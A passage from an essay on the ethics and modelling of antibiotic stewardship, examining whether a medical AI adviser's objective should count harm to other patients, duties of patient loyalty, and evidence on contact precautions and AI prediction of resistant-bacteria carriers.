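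The dilemma exists as long as using a drug less slows the rise of resistance, even if resistance never falls. If the loss of effectiveness is permanent, sparing a drug that still works is worth more than it would be if the loss could be reversed. Once the drug has failed, sparing it no longer helps.

Treatment can also stop an infection from spreading, and this benefit to others may outweigh the harm from resistance. Porco and colleagues include this benefit, which is why their simpler model has no tragedy. Colman and colleagues leave it out, since φ in their game doesn't depend on how many people get treated. The omission matters little for a bladder infection, because the bacteria usually come from the woman's own gut and curing her prevents few infections in other people. It would matter a great deal for scabies, a skin infestation that spreads within households. *Why does scabies persist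 despite effective treatment?* describes a game in which each person's treatment protects the rest of the household, and the danger is that too few people get treated.

Doctors might also correct themselves as resistance grows. In Chen and Fu's model, prescribing habits shift towards whichever choice has recently had the better results. Resistant bacteria take over above a critical rate of prescribing, and the cost to society is lowest at exactly that rate. If habits change slowly, prescribing swings between too much and too little, and resistance surges each time. Prescribing settles at the best rate without any central authority if habits change quickly.

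This hopeful result depends on Chen and Fu's assumption that treating a resistant infection has a worse overall payoff than leaving it untreated, which makes prescribing a losing choice once resistance is common. In Colman and colleagues' game, an antibiotic is at worst useless, so doctors who learn from their own patients' results never have a reason to stop prescribing. Fast feedback therefore helps only if it shows prescribers a disadvantage of treatment. Retraining a medical AI system every few months would let it learn quickly, but it would learn to prescribe less only if its data recorded such disadvantages.

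### When one system advises many patients

Each player in these games is too small to affect the level of resistance. Porco and colleagues hold the risk of infection fixed when they analyse one person's choice, but let the treatment rate determine that risk when they analyse the whole population. A doctor treating one woman is making a single decision and can reasonably take the local level of resistance as given. A system that advises thousands of similar women gives them all the same answer, so its developers are choosing a policy, even if they don't intend to.

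This can change what a system with a patient-only objective recommends. Suppose one system advises all 1,000 people in the worked example, and its objective is the sum of their results. That sum is −1,000 if everyone gets a course and 0 if nobody does, so the system recommends that nobody get one. The objective doesn't need to include harm to non-patients, because everyone harmed is a patient.

If the system advises only 100 of the 1,000, each course still gives its patient 1 unit of benefit but harms the people the system serves by only 100 × 0.002 = 0.2 units, so the system recommends the course to all 100. The harm to its own patients would equal the benefit if it served 500 people. In the rule for the running case, 0.15 × *L* − *F* > λ × *H*, the system behaves as if λ were the share of *H* that falls on people it serves.

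This is an odd way to set a weight, because the system would become more sparing with antibiotics as the company sold it to more clinics, even though no patient's condition had changed. The share measures how many of the people harmed are customers and doesn't measure how much their health matters.

Economists find the same pattern among firms. In Albert's model, clinics that compete for fee-paying patients prescribe too much because they ignore their own effect on resistance, since each is too small to change it much. *Antibiotic resistance, drug prices, and entry* (Jia and Ma, 2026) compares ways of selling antibiotics. Ordinary price competition leads to the most resistance. Health plans that ration the drug do better because they bear part of the later cost of resistance, and a single seller takes all of that cost into account.

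But size does not guarantee good results. Jia and Ma's single seller also charges a high price. Albert's single clinic prescribes too little, because more infections mean more paying patients. A medical AI system could develop a similar fault if its objective were the number of infections cured, since more infections would give it more to cure. An objective that counted the time people spend healthy would avoid this.

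Giving many patients the same advice also has effects that no single doctor could produce. *Factors favouring the evolution of multidrug resistance in bacteria* describes simulations in which using the same drugs across different groups of patients favoured bacteria that resist several drugs, though nobody has yet tested this with real data. Uniform treatment can also help. *Informed Switching Strongly Decreases the Prevalence of Antibiotic Resistance in Hospital Wards* models a ward that pools its patients' test results and, when resistance to one of two drugs seems to have died out there, uses only that drug. In both cases the effect depends on how patients are treated as a group, so a system cannot evaluate it by scoring each patient separately.

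### Why ordinary training misses the harm

Training already adds up results over thousands of patients, so a developer might expect the system to learn the better policy by itself. It usually won't, because of how the sum is built. Standard methods treat the patients in the training data as independent, which here means assuming that one patient's treatment has no effect on another's outcome. If *a*₁ is the first patient's treatment and *u*₁ her outcome, the program looks for the treatments that maximise

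*u*₁(*a*₁) + *u*₂(*a*₂) + … + *u*ₙ(*a*ₙ)

Each treatment affects only one term, so the total is highest when each patient gets whatever is best for her alone. A million more patients would not change that. To count the harm that patients' treatments do to one another, each outcome has to depend on everyone's treatment:

*u*₁(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) + *u*₂(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) + … + *u*ₙ(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ)

Suppose a woman takes ciprofloxacin on the program's recommendation in March, and in November her neighbour has an infection that resists it. Since nothing links their records, the program's data show only that ciprofloxacin now works less often in that area. Retraining on those data leads the program to recommend something else, but does not account for how its earlier recommendations contributed to the resistance. Reinforcement learning has the same gap if it treats each patient as a separate episode.

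The assumption is false for resistant bacteria. *Transmission of drug-resistant bacteria in a hospital-community model stratified by patient risk* notes that they often spread through hospital networks when carriers transfer or return from the community. Ignoring such links can reverse a conclusion. In *Epidemiology of antibiotic resistance in hospitals*, Lipsitch, Bergstrom and Levin modelled a hospital that uses a drug to which no resistance has yet appeared there. Patients who took the drug were more likely to carry bacteria resistant to other drugs, but those bacteria became less common in the hospital as use of the drug increased. One possible explanation is that the drug clears a patient's ordinary bacteria, which leaves room for resistant ones, but also cures carriers who would have infected others. A program trained on individual records would capture only the higher risk among patients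 who took the drug.

Developers therefore need a model of how bacteria spread and how resistance responds to antibiotic use. They could then train the system on a simulated ward or town instead of separate patients. The objective could remain patient-only, but the results would depend on the quality of the simulation. That includes its uncertain assumptions about whether resistance falls when antibiotic use falls and whether treatment prevents spread.

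### People who never enter the sum

Even with a perfect simulation, a patient-only objective leaves out people whom the system does not serve. Hospitals already face this problem with infection control. *Strategic interactions in multi-institutional epidemics of antibiotic resistance* (2005) reports that hospitals that share patients have an incentive to rely on each other's spending on infection control, and that the incentive grows with the number of hospitals in the area. Its models therefore predict more resistance in urban hospitals than in rural ones. Ramanan Laxminarayan likewise says in One Health Trust's *Government subsidies could be key to containing hospital born infections* (2022) that hospitals in a shared area currently lack an incentive to invest heavily in infection control. Separate patient-only AI systems in those hospitals would face the same incentive to leave restraint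 to the others. Ito, Wada and colleagues report in *Barriers to the widespread adoption of diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025) that some members of the public would like a similar arrangement for themselves.

The sum also leaves out people who are not yet ill. A training set contains people who sought care, so it omits someone who will have her first serious infection in ten years. In Jia and Ma's two-period model, which counts future patients, a person should get the drug today only if her benefit is at least as large as the extra harm her use causes to everyone who takes it in the next period. An objective that covers only the first period counts that harm as zero.

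These two gaps compound. A system that serves 600 of the 1,000 people in the worked example would count a harm of 1.2 for each course, more than the benefit of 1, and would recommend restraint. If half of that harm occurred after the period its objective covers, the system would count only 0.6 and recommend the course to everyone.

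## Whether a duty to the patient allows harm to others to count

A developer could change the system's objective to count effects on the woman's neighbour and on a stranger who falls ill in ten years. This would correct the omission, but it might betray the patient's trust. A patient who asks for medical advice usually assumes the adviser wants what is best for her, and some doctors and ethicists hold that nobody else's interests may influence the answer.

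### The case for strict loyalty

Norman Levinsky, who chaired the medicine department at Boston University, stated this view bluntly in a 1984 essay. Doctors, he wrote, must do "everything they believe may benefit each patient without regard to cost". Ubel (2002), in *Physicians, Thou Shalt Ration*, quotes him in order to disagree, but also explains why so many people find the view convincing. The argument runs roughly as follows:

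1. Patients tell an adviser the truth and accept treatment because they believe the adviser is on their side.
2. An adviser who weighs strangers' interests against a patient's is not on her side.
3. So strangers' interests must stay out of the advice.

The claim about trust is plausible. Doctors have a fiduciary duty, meaning a duty to act for someone who cannot easily protect her own interests. Patients know less than their doctors, depend on them for drugs they cannot order themselves, and have a lot to lose. Ubel notes that a car mechanic also knows more than the customer, but the stakes are lower. A patient who suspects her doctor of holding back treatment may not mention a symptom or a risky habit, and her care then suffers. In *Hammonds v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Company*, an American court likewise said that the law protects confidentiality to encourage patients to be frank.

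Under an integrated objective, the system in the running case recommends the broad drug only if *L*, the woman's loss from a failed first drug, is large enough. A woman who knows this can do better by exaggerating her pain, which gives the system worse information. She has no reason to exaggerate under a patient-only objective, because it already favours whatever is best for her.

It is less clear that an adviser deserts the patient by giving strangers any weight at all. Under the World Medical Association's *WMA International Code of Medical Ethics* (2022), a doctor's primary duty is to the individual patient, but she also has a responsibility to the populations she serves and to society, "including future generations", and must be a fair steward of shared resources. The Code does not specify how to weigh these duties against each other, so it can be read in very different ways. If the patient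 always comes first, effects on others can only break ties, and the woman gets the broad drug even when it works in 81% of women and the narrow drug in 80%. If "primary" means only that the patient counts for more than a stranger, λ could be anything below 1.

Levinsky was also writing about money. Ubel attributes part of the hostility to rationing to suspicion about who gains, since the savings may go to an insurer's profits instead of other patients. No one can take an antibiotic's effectiveness as profit, and what one patient gives up benefits people who would otherwise have had a resistant infection. But where the narrow-spectrum drug is also cheaper, a hospital could choose it to save money and claim to be protecting the public.

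Pellegrino (1986), in *Rationing Health Care*, feared mixed motives of this kind. American payment schemes had begun to reward doctors and hospitals for providing less care, and he argued that a doctor working under them becomes the agent of the system instead of the patient. He still wanted doctors to act as gatekeepers by using only treatments that work and that benefit the patient, which saves society's resources without any conflict. His principle rules out unnecessary antibiotics, but it does not help with the running case, where the woman's chances are 15 points better on the broad drug.

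Even if advice must be loyal to the patient, other people's interests could still shape which treatments are available. *The Physician as Rationer* (2012) distinguishes three views of the doctor's role: she should fight for her patients and refuse to ration, accept limits set outside the relationship, or weigh society's interests herself at the bedside. These roughly match ignoring effects on others, limiting them, and weighing them against the patient's benefit. A doctor who accepts outside limits can still give her patient the best of the treatments that remain. Howard Hiatt, whom Ubel quotes alongside Levinsky, asked doctors in 1975 to do "all that is permitted" for the patient, which requires someone to decide what is permitted.

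Ubel doubts that strict loyalty to patients can coexist for long with outside limits on care, because a doctor who owes her patient everything has a reason to get around the rules. When Oregon tried to stop paying for less important treatments under its health programme for poor people, doctors found loopholes, such as recording several low-priority diagnoses at once. Ubel reports that the plan saved no money.

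### The case for counting other people

The woman with the bladder infection could also infect others. Battin and colleagues examine this double role in their book *The Patient as Victim and Vector* (reviewed in Borovečki, 2022), where a vector is someone who carries infection to others. *Fairness in the Use of Information About Carriers of Resistant Infections* applies the idea to resistance and argues that people with resistant infections are victims as well as vectors, and have a claim to be treated as victims. Someone can also be a vector without feeling ill. Jamrozik and Selgelid (2020), in *Invisible epidemics*, think this matters most when the microbe spreads easily, does serious harm or resists treatment.

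The double role makes it harder to treat the patient's interests as opposed to those of strangers. If the narrow drug fails the woman, her bacteria are probably resistant to it, perhaps because of drugs that other people took. In that case, she would have been better off if those people had used antibiotics more sparingly, and it is awkward for her to want that protection while refusing to give it. Anyone who might one day need an antibiotic therefore has a reason for restraint, but how much restraint remains an open question.

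Another argument appeals to the "duty of easy rescue". Most people think that someone who can prevent a great harm with only a small sacrifice should do so. *Developing an Ethical Evaluation Framework for Coercive Antimicrobial Stewardship Policies* traces this duty to Peter Singer's work on giving to charity. *Stewardship According to Context*, which concerns antibiotics on farms, states the duty more precisely. A person or group ought to prevent harm to others if the sacrifice is bearable and small compared with the harm prevented. Giubilini (2019), in *Antibiotic resistance as a tragedy of the commons*, applies the duty to patients. He regards cutting antibiotic use as mainly a collective responsibility, to which each person owes a fair contribution.

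*Developing an Ethical Evaluation Framework* points out that the argument works for antibiotics only if going without them protects others and the patient can reasonably bear it. Both conditions are more doubtful for the woman with a bladder infection than for someone with a sore throat that is nearly better.

Also, the duty belongs to the patient, so even if the woman ought to accept a slightly worse drug, it does not follow that her doctor or a computer program may choose it for her without telling her. The papers on stewardship treat easy rescue as a reason for governments to enforce, through policy, a duty that people already have. That supports setting limits openly, or asking the woman, much more than it supports an adviser who secretly adjusts the recommendation.

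Littmann and Viens ask whether people who do not exist yet can make claims on anyone alive today, and note that moral theories give very different answers. They also say the exchange is uneven, because a patient now would accept a risk for an uncertain benefit to others later. But many people who will have a resistant infection in the next twenty years are already alive, so the case for counting future patients does not depend entirely on people not yet born. Uncertainty about the benefit is a reason to give it less weight, but not to ignore it.

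### Mild infection, sepsis and the end of life

For mild infections, loyalty and concern for others often lead to the same advice, because antibiotics have side effects. Modlin's example is a COVID-19 patient in hospital who has a 7% chance of also having a bacterial infection. Giving an antibiotic scores +100 if the bacterial infection is there and −20 if it isn't. Withholding one scores −150 if the infection is there and +5 if it isn't. The averages are

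antibiotic: 0.07 × 100 − 0.93 × 20 = −11.6

no antibiotic: −0.07 × 150 + 0.93 × 5 = −5.85

so the patient does better without the drug. The scores are Modlin's own judgement, and different ones could reverse the result. With these scores, the patient starts to gain from an antibiotic once the chance of a bacterial infection passes about 9%. If the weighted harm to others were 10 on the same scale, the threshold would rise to about 13%. Loyalty and counting others would then disagree only about patients whose chance lies between 9% and 13%.

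For those patients, strict loyalty is hard to defend. Someone with a 10% chance of infection gains 2.5 points from the drug, a fortieth of the value of treating a real infection. Michael Millar, whose position Modlin describes, would withhold antibiotics from many more people. He starts from contractualism, the theory that people should act on principles nobody could reasonably reject, and would reserve antibiotics for a "substantial risk of irretrievable harm", meaning a risk greater than those people accept in daily life, such as driving a car. Patients who risk only a few more days of bladder pain would not receive them.

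Modlin replies that doctors would struggle to apply this threshold in a clinic and that it undervalues their special relationship with the patient. Modlin also argues that professional norms rule out even a slight increase in avoidable risk to a patient for the community's sake. Those norms describe how doctors think now and can be mistaken, though a policy that conflicts with them may well fail in practice.

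There is much less room for disagreement about sepsis. If a broad-spectrum antibiotic raises the patient's chance of survival by even one percentage point, and each life counts equally, harm to others could outweigh that benefit only if every hundred such courses killed more than one other person. The duty of easy rescue does not apply either, because a higher risk of death is not a small sacrifice. Any method of counting harm to others that would routinely lead doctors to withhold antibiotics from septic patients is probably wrong.

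Antimicrobial use in dying patients is a harder case. Cimiotti, Tufts and colleagues (2024), in *How Should Focus Be Shifted From Individual Preference to Collective Wisdom*, cite estimates that as many as 77% of patients in end-of-life or comfort care receive an antimicrobial, although only 15% meet the criteria for one. The drugs often fail to relieve symptoms, and do not significantly lengthen or improve life. Cimiotti and colleagues want clinicians to emphasize individual autonomy less and fairness to everyone more. But an adviser loyal to the patient would also reject most of these prescriptions. Curing an infection can even prolong a patient's suffering from the disease that is killing her.

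The real conflict arises when a dying woman has a painful bladder infection that an antibiotic would treat. She will not live long enough to have a resistant infection later, so *F*, the later harm to herself, is close to zero. A patient-only objective therefore favours the antibiotic more strongly than it would for a younger woman. An integrated objective could favour withholding it. If that objective measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health, relieving two weeks of pain counts for very little, while the harm to others stays the same because her bacteria can still spread to other patients. A developer who thinks it would be wrong to refuse her the drug would have to give extra value to comfort at the end of life or exempt such patients.

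### Whether one prescription makes a difference

These comparisons assume that a single prescription does some harm to others. A sceptic can reply that it almost certainly does no detectable harm. People raise the same doubt about climate change. One person's drive to work does not change the weather, so perhaps she has a good reason to cycle but no strict duty to do so. *Taxing Meat* considers this objection for shoppers who buy meat from animals raised with antibiotics, and concedes that a single purchase probably makes no relevant difference to resistance.

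One answer relies on expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose 10,000 courses of an antibiotic cause ten resistant infections in other people. Most courses harm nobody, but a doctor who cannot tell which ones do should count each as an average of 0.001 infections. Doctors already reason this way about side effects. If a drug causes a dangerous reaction in one patient in 1,000, they do not conclude that the other 999 faced no risk. The average is only a rough guide to the effect of one more course, however, because another course may do no further harm once resistant bacteria are dominant.

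Giubilini argues that people who share a collective duty each owe a fair contribution, whether or not their own part makes a difference. *Taxing Meat* similarly defends a tax on meat produced with antibiotics as fair, even if each purchase adds imperceptibly to resistance. This argument works best when somebody has defined the shares. Without a common rule, a doctor cannot tell whether her patient's fair share is a narrower-spectrum antibiotic, a shorter course or nothing. If other doctors prescribe freely, her patient gives something up and protects hardly anyone. It also seems unfair to ask as much of a woman with repeated infections as of one who needs an antibiotic once in ten years.

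Harm within a household is easier to account for, because a patient's partner or child faces a more direct risk from her resistant bacteria than a stranger does. The ordinary duty not to harm people needlessly rules out a useless prescription without any theory of collective responsibility. But most of the people whom resistance harms live outside the household.

The sceptic's point has little force when applied to a widely used AI system, because its developers are choosing a policy. The developers also don't need to settle whether restraint is a strict duty or only something there is good reason to do. They can represent a modest reason with a small λ in an integrated objective.

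### Bentham's calculus and the AI prescriber

In *Developing moral AI to support antimicrobial decision making*, Bolton, Badea and colleagues (2022) asked what an AI prescriber should do if it counted the effects on everyone. They applied a method from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham that rates an action on seven features. Bentham was an early advocate of utilitarianism, the view that right actions produce the most happiness overall.

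| Feature | What it measures | Rating for starting an antibiotic |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | How strong the benefit is | Highly positive, since treatment may save a life |
| Duration | How long it lasts | Positive |
| Certainty | How likely it is | Neutral without more information |
| Propinquity | How soon it comes | Neutral without more information |
| Fecundity | The chance that more of the same follows | Not rated |
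| Purity | The chance that the opposite does not follow | Not rated |
| Extent | How many people it affects | Immensely negative, since resistance may affect everyone |

Bolton and colleagues conclude that the benefit to the patient would have to outweigh the harm to everyone else. They think this could happen only if the patient were a "utility monster", an imaginary being who gets vastly more happiness from things than other people do. Taken literally, this conclusion rules out nearly all antibiotic treatment, including the septic patient's.

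The mistake is in the row on extent, which compares the benefit of one course with the harm of resistance from everyone's courses together. It should use the marginal harm, which is the harm that one more course adds. Suppose that, in the group of 1,000 people, each course gives its patient 1 unit of health and does the group 0.5 units of harm in total. If everyone takes a course, the benefits add up to 1,000 and the harms to 500. The course would be forbidden if one patient's benefit of 1 were compared with the whole harm of 500. It is allowed if 1 is compared with 0.5, or 1,000 with 500.

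Comparing the benefit of one course of antibiotics with the harm that course does to others can still favor withholding it from the patient, as it does in the original version of the example, where each course does 2 units of harm. But the result depends on an estimate for a particular drug in a particular place, so a utilitarian has no general reason to oppose antibiotics.

Bolton and colleagues come close to this comparison when they suggest that AI models could estimate how much a chosen drug adds to resistance and weigh that against its chance of working. The two unrated rows, purity and fecundity, could also help. Purity could include the patient's own risk of a resistant infection later, and fecundity could include the infections in other people that her cure prevents.

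Their paper calls for a balance between the patient and "wider and future society", but the version of utilitarianism they prefer maximises the average happiness of people who are alive now, which leaves out everyone born later. They do not insist on utilitarianism, and suggest that systems could follow different ethical frameworks depending on the views of developers, regulators and users. They cite the duties that Britain's General Medical Council sets for doctors in support of both a utilitarian reading and one based on duty, which suggests that such codes do little to settle how much weight to give harm to others.

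### Exceptions that medicine already accepts

Doctors already put other people's safety ahead of a patient's wishes in some situations. In many countries they must report certain infections, such as tuberculosis, to the health authorities even if the patient objects. Many legal systems also allow or require doctors to warn someone in serious danger, such as a person a patient has threatened to kill. The World Medical Association permits doctors to break confidentiality in exceptional cases, when a significant and overriding ethical obligation requires it and there is no other solution. Even then, they must limit what they disclose, to whom and for how long.

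Some tuberculosis programmes have patients take their drugs while someone watches. *Ethical aspects of directly observed treatment for tuberculosis* argues that a community that restricts people for its own protection owes them something in return, such as compensation for lost time and income. It criticises programmes so rigid that patients cannot combine treatment with daily work, or must walk long distances for it however ill they are. *Infection control for third-party benefit* adds that compulsion is usually easier to justify after voluntary measures have been tried.

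In cases of reporting and warning, the danger to others is serious and comes from this particular patient. The rules are public, so she can know them before she speaks. Her treatment is also no worse, because reporting her to the health authorities does not mean giving her a weaker drug. Restraint with antibiotics, by contrast, prevents harm that is spread thinly over people nobody can name, and it lowers the patient's chance of cure. The accepted exceptions therefore show that loyalty to the patient has limits, but not that a doctor may choose a less effective drug for the public's sake.

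They are more useful as a guide to how a doctor or hospital could ask for such a sacrifice. The request would follow a known rule, come after gentler options, and offer the patient something in return. The woman with the bladder infection might get a phone call after two days and an immediate switch to the broad drug if the narrow one has not worked.

### Whether a machine owes what a doctor owes

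Pellegrino regards the oath as a public commitment that binds doctors to special obligations, but a program cannot take an oath. The World Medical Association addresses its Code to physicians, although it encourages others in healthcare to adopt the same principles. Any duties a medical AI system has to a patient are really duties of the people who build it, buy it and act on its output. Bolton and colleagues expect that developers will have to answer for recommendations much as clinicians already do.

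Most of the reasons for a doctor's loyalty to the patient also apply to a medical AI system. A patient who types her symptoms into one usually knows less medicine than was used to build it, has as much to lose as she would in a clinic, and must decide how frank to be. Unless the system controls which drugs her doctor may order, she is legally less dependent on it than on a doctor, because it cannot prescribe.

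In one respect, a system is better placed than a doctor to weigh strangers' interests, because it can apply the same λ to every patient. A doctor deciding at the bedside may ask more of a patient she dislikes and less of one who complains. Outsiders can also check λ if the developer lets them. The system has no salary or reputation to protect, but its owner does, and could easily set λ to favor cheap drugs while presenting it as a measure of the public good.

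Patients would need to know that the system gives weight to harm to others. Under the World Medical Association's Code, a doctor who acts on behalf of third parties must tell the patient at the outset and obtain her consent. A system with an integrated objective acts partly on behalf of third parties in every recommendation. The label "best for you" would be false for the narrow drug, because the woman's chances are 80% on that drug and 95% on the broad one. An accurate screen would show both figures and explain that the narrow drug protects other people. She might then ask for the broad drug, and if the developer always grants that request, the objective is again patient-only for everyone who asks.

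## Isolating a patient to protect others

Isolating a hospital patient who carries resistant bacteria usually doesn't benefit her. She already has the bacteria, so isolation protects only the people around her, and it may make her own care worse. Limiting antibiotic use, by contrast, can benefit the patient as well as others.

Most of the research concerns two kinds of bacteria, methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* (MRSA) and vancomycin-resistant enterococci (VRE). Both can cause serious infections in patients with wounds, catheters or weak immune systems. O'Hara, Calfee and colleagues (2019) explain in *Optimizing Contact Precautions to Curb the Spread of Antibiotic-resistant Bacteria in Hospitals* that health workers pick up resistant bacteria on their gloves and gowns while caring for patients and can carry them to the next bed. Hospitals try to prevent this with contact precautions.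 They isolate a patient who carries the bacteria, usually in a single room, and everyone who treats her wears a fresh gown and gloves.

### The isolation rule

If harm to other patients counts as much as harm to the carrier, a hospital should isolate a patient when

*p* × *T* × *H* > *B*

Here *p* is the chance that she carries the bacteria, and *T* is the number of transmissions that isolating a carrier prevents. *H* is now the average harm from one transmission, counting the many cases where the new carrier never falls ill. *B* is the burden of isolation on the patient. An objective that gives other people less weight multiplies the left side by λ.

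A patient-only objective sets *H* to zero, which makes the left side zero. If isolation has any burden, the system therefore never recommends it, however dangerous the microbe is.

### What isolation does to the patient

*Safety of patients isolated for infection control* (Stelfox, Bates and Redelmeier, 2003) is the best-known study of the burden on isolated patients. It compared each of 150 patients isolated for MRSA at two North American hospitals with two similar patients who were not isolated. Isolated patients had 20 preventable adverse events per 1,000 days, such as falls, pressure sores and errors with fluids, compared with 3 for the others. Staff failed to record vital signs as ordered for 51% of isolated patients and 31% of the rest, and days without a doctor's note were twice as common for isolated patients. A higher share of isolated patients died (17% against 10%), but the difference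 may have been due to chance.

One likely cause is that staff visit less often when they have to put on a gown first. *Patient Isolation Precautions*, a review, reports that room entries, time in the room and physical contact are about half the usual level. Isolated patients also tend to be more anxious, although one of the studies in *Patient Experiences and Perceptions with Infections Due to Multidrug-Resistant Organisms* found no link. The Hospitalist's *What are the effects of isolation precautions on hospital outcomes* reports that 737 patients isolated for MRSA in Toronto stayed in hospital for an average of 11.9 days, compared with 9.1 for similar patients.

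Carriers are often sicker to begin with, which could explain much of this. The 2022 US guideline, *Strategies to prevent methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus transmission and infection in acute-care hospitals*, discounts most of the observational studies for that reason. However, sicker patients should also have more unpreventable adverse events, and in Stelfox and colleagues' data these were about equally common in both groups (11 and 12 per 1,000 days).

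The guideline relies instead on the BUGG randomised trial, *Universal glove and gown use and acquisition of antibiotic-resistant bacteria* (2013), which covered 26,180 patients in 20 American intensive care units. Staff in some units wore gloves and gowns for every patient, while staff in the others wore them mainly for known carriers of resistant bacteria. Staff who wore them for every patient entered rooms less often, 4.28 times an hour compared with 5.24, but their patients did not have more adverse events. The guideline concludes that current evidence does not show that contact precautions cause adverse events.

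That claim goes further than the BUGG trial supports, because known carriers were under precautions in both groups, so the trial did not compare isolating a carrier with leaving her among the other patients. Its patients were also in intensive care, where someone came in every 14 minutes. On an ordinary ward, fewer visits could mean that nobody helps a frail patient to the toilet. *Contact precautions for MRSA and VRE* (Martin, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) cites a health system where non-infectious adverse events among these carriers fell by 72% after it stopped isolating them. Carriers being sicker than other patients is less likely to explain this result, because it compares carriers before and after the change, but other things in those hospitals may also have changed.

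### How much spread it prevents

Huerta, Nelson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Targeted vs Standard Contact Precautions and Transmission of Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus* that no randomised trial has shown a clinically significant benefit from using precautions for every patient with MRSA or VRE. In the BUGG trial, universal gloves and gowns made no clear difference to the number of patients who acquired MRSA or VRE. Fewer patients acquired MRSA, but this could be because staff in those units also cleaned their hands more often on leaving a room (78% of the time against 63%). The trial is again weak evidence about *T*, because it tested only extending precautions to everyone else.

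The strongest evidence that precautions work comes from US veterans' hospitals, which tested nearly all patients for MRSA. Khader, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Contact Precautions and Transmission of Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus*, fitted a model of transmission to 8.4 million tests from 108 of these hospitals. They estimated that carriers under precautions were 47% less likely to pass MRSA on. They had no record of what staff did, so they assumed every patient who tested positive was under precautions.

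During the COVID-19 pandemic, veterans' hospitals could suspend screening and precautions. *Estimating Changes in Facility Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus (MRSA) Infection Rates* (Khader, Haroldsen and colleagues, 2026) compared 121 of these hospitals. In the simplest analysis, MRSA infection rates were about 48% higher at hospitals that had suspended both, but much of that gap existed before the pandemic. In the fullest analysis, the gap shrank to about 13%, with a margin of error from roughly 11% lower to 43% higher. The results are therefore consistent with a substantial effect or none. Masks and gowns worn because of the pandemic may also have prevented some of the spread even where hospitals had suspended their usual precautions.

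Another hospital ended precautions for MRSA carriers in December 2020, and its MRSA infection rate fell from 4.22 to 2.98 per 10,000 patient-days. *Impact of discontinuation of contact precautions* also used DNA sequencing to identify infections passed between patients, and found 7 before the change and 11 after. The rate of these infections barely changed after adjusting for time at risk, but with so few cases it could have fallen by two thirds or more than doubled.

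Huerta and colleagues tested a compromise in a small trial. An intensive care unit in Tennessee alternated every two months between precautions for all MRSA and VRE patients and precautions only for those most likely to spread the bacteria, such as patients with open wounds, uncontrolled diarrhoea or pneumonia. There were 13 hospital-acquired infections under each policy. But among patients with nasal swabs on arrival and departure, 6.5% picked up MRSA under the targeted policy and 3.0% under the standard one. The targeted policy seems unlikely to explain this difference, since on an average day it exempted only 0.56 of the unit's roughly 33 patients from precautions. Medication errors were less common under the targeted policy (13 against 22), while falls and pressure injuries were about equal.

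These studies suggest that precautions reduce the spread of MRSA, but that the effect on infections is too small for most studies to detect. *T* is probably smallest where staff already clean their hands reliably, as 95% did in the Tennessee unit. A trial that compares hand hygiene alone with hand hygiene plus gloves and gowns would measure *T* more directly, and *Hand hygiene versus additional non-sterile gloves and gowns use to prevent sepsis* describes a plan for one in preterm babies who carry resistant bacteria.

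In the survey by Martin and colleagues, 35% of 37 hospitals had already stopped using routine precautions for MRSA, up from 7% in a 2015 survey. None had stopped using them for carbapenem-resistant Enterobacterales, gut bacteria that withstand some of the most powerful antibiotics. The isolation rule gives a reason for this difference, since *H* is much larger when few drugs are left to treat an infection. Fewer than half of the invited hospitals replied, so the true share could be quite different.

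### From known carriers to suspected ones

Suppose, for example, that a known MRSA carrier under ordinary care passes the bacteria to 0.2 other patients on average, and that isolation halves this, so *T* is 0.1. Suppose also that one in ten new carriers develops an infection. Isolating 100 known carriers for a week each would then prevent 10 transmissions and one infection.

If isolation caused all of the 17 extra preventable events per 1,000 days that Stelfox and colleagues found, it would also cause about 12 such events among those 100 carriers. Isolation would then be justified only if one infection were more than 12 times as bad as an average adverse event. That could be true of a bloodstream infection, but not of an infected cut. If isolation causes no adverse events, the burden is mostly loneliness and anxiety, and preventing far milder infections would justify isolation. The uncertainty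 about *B* therefore matters at least as much as the uncertainty about *T*.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to find likely carriers instead of testing everyone. Of 1,000 patients, 20 carry the bacteria. The model flags 80% of carriers (a sensitivity of 80%) and wrongly flags 10% of non-carriers (a specificity of 90%).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 16 | 4 | 20 |
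| Non-carriers | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 flagged patients carry the bacteria, so *p* is 14%. The model flags 80% of carriers and only 10% of non-carriers, but non-carriers are so much more common that they account for the other 98 flagged patients. Isolating all 114 would impose the same burden on each patient as before but prevent about a seventh as many transmissions per patient. On the pessimistic figures for harm, an infection would now have to be about 85 times as bad as an average adverse event for isolation to prevent as much harm as it causes.

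The developers could make the model stricter. If it flagged half of the carriers and 1% of the others, about half of the flagged patients would be carriers, but the model would miss 10 of the 20 carriers. A better use of the original model is to decide whom to swab. Khader and colleagues assumed in the 2021 study that a screening result takes about 12 hours. If the hospital isolated flagged patients only until the result arrived, the 98 non-carriers would spend a total of 49 days in isolation, instead of 686 if each stayed for a week. The swab would miss some carriers, so a few would leave isolation too early.

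Before AI, hospitals already predicted carriage more crudely, from past test results. In the veterans' hospitals, 58% of the admissions that required precautions required them from the first day because the patient had tested positive in the past year. Some of those patients had probably lost the bacteria by then.

### A prediction model in a working hospital

Tang, Shepard and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Clostridioides difficile Infection Prevention Efforts in a Hospital Setting With AI*, tested a prediction model in practice at the University of Michigan's hospital. Each morning the model estimates which patients are likely to develop a *C. difficile* infection during the rest of their stay, not which patients already carry the bacterium. Doctors of high-risk patients received alerts to reconsider unnecessary antibiotics and acid-suppressing drugs, and to order a door sign telling everyone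 to wash their hands with soap and water, since alcohol gel does not kill the spores. Pharmacists also reviewed these patients' drugs.

Tang and colleagues compared 39,046 hospital stays in the year before the model was introduced with 40,515 in the year after. They decided against randomising patients because one patient's infection affects another's risk. After adjustment for differences between the two groups, the infection rate did not change meaningfully, at 5.76 per 10,000 patient-days before and 5.65 after.

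To keep alerts to about five a week on each unit, Tang and colleagues chose a threshold at which the model would catch 31% of future infections. If the measures prevented 30% of the infections among flagged patients, the total would fall by only about 9%. The study was too small to detect a fall that small, since its margin of error ran from a 25% fall to a 20% rise.

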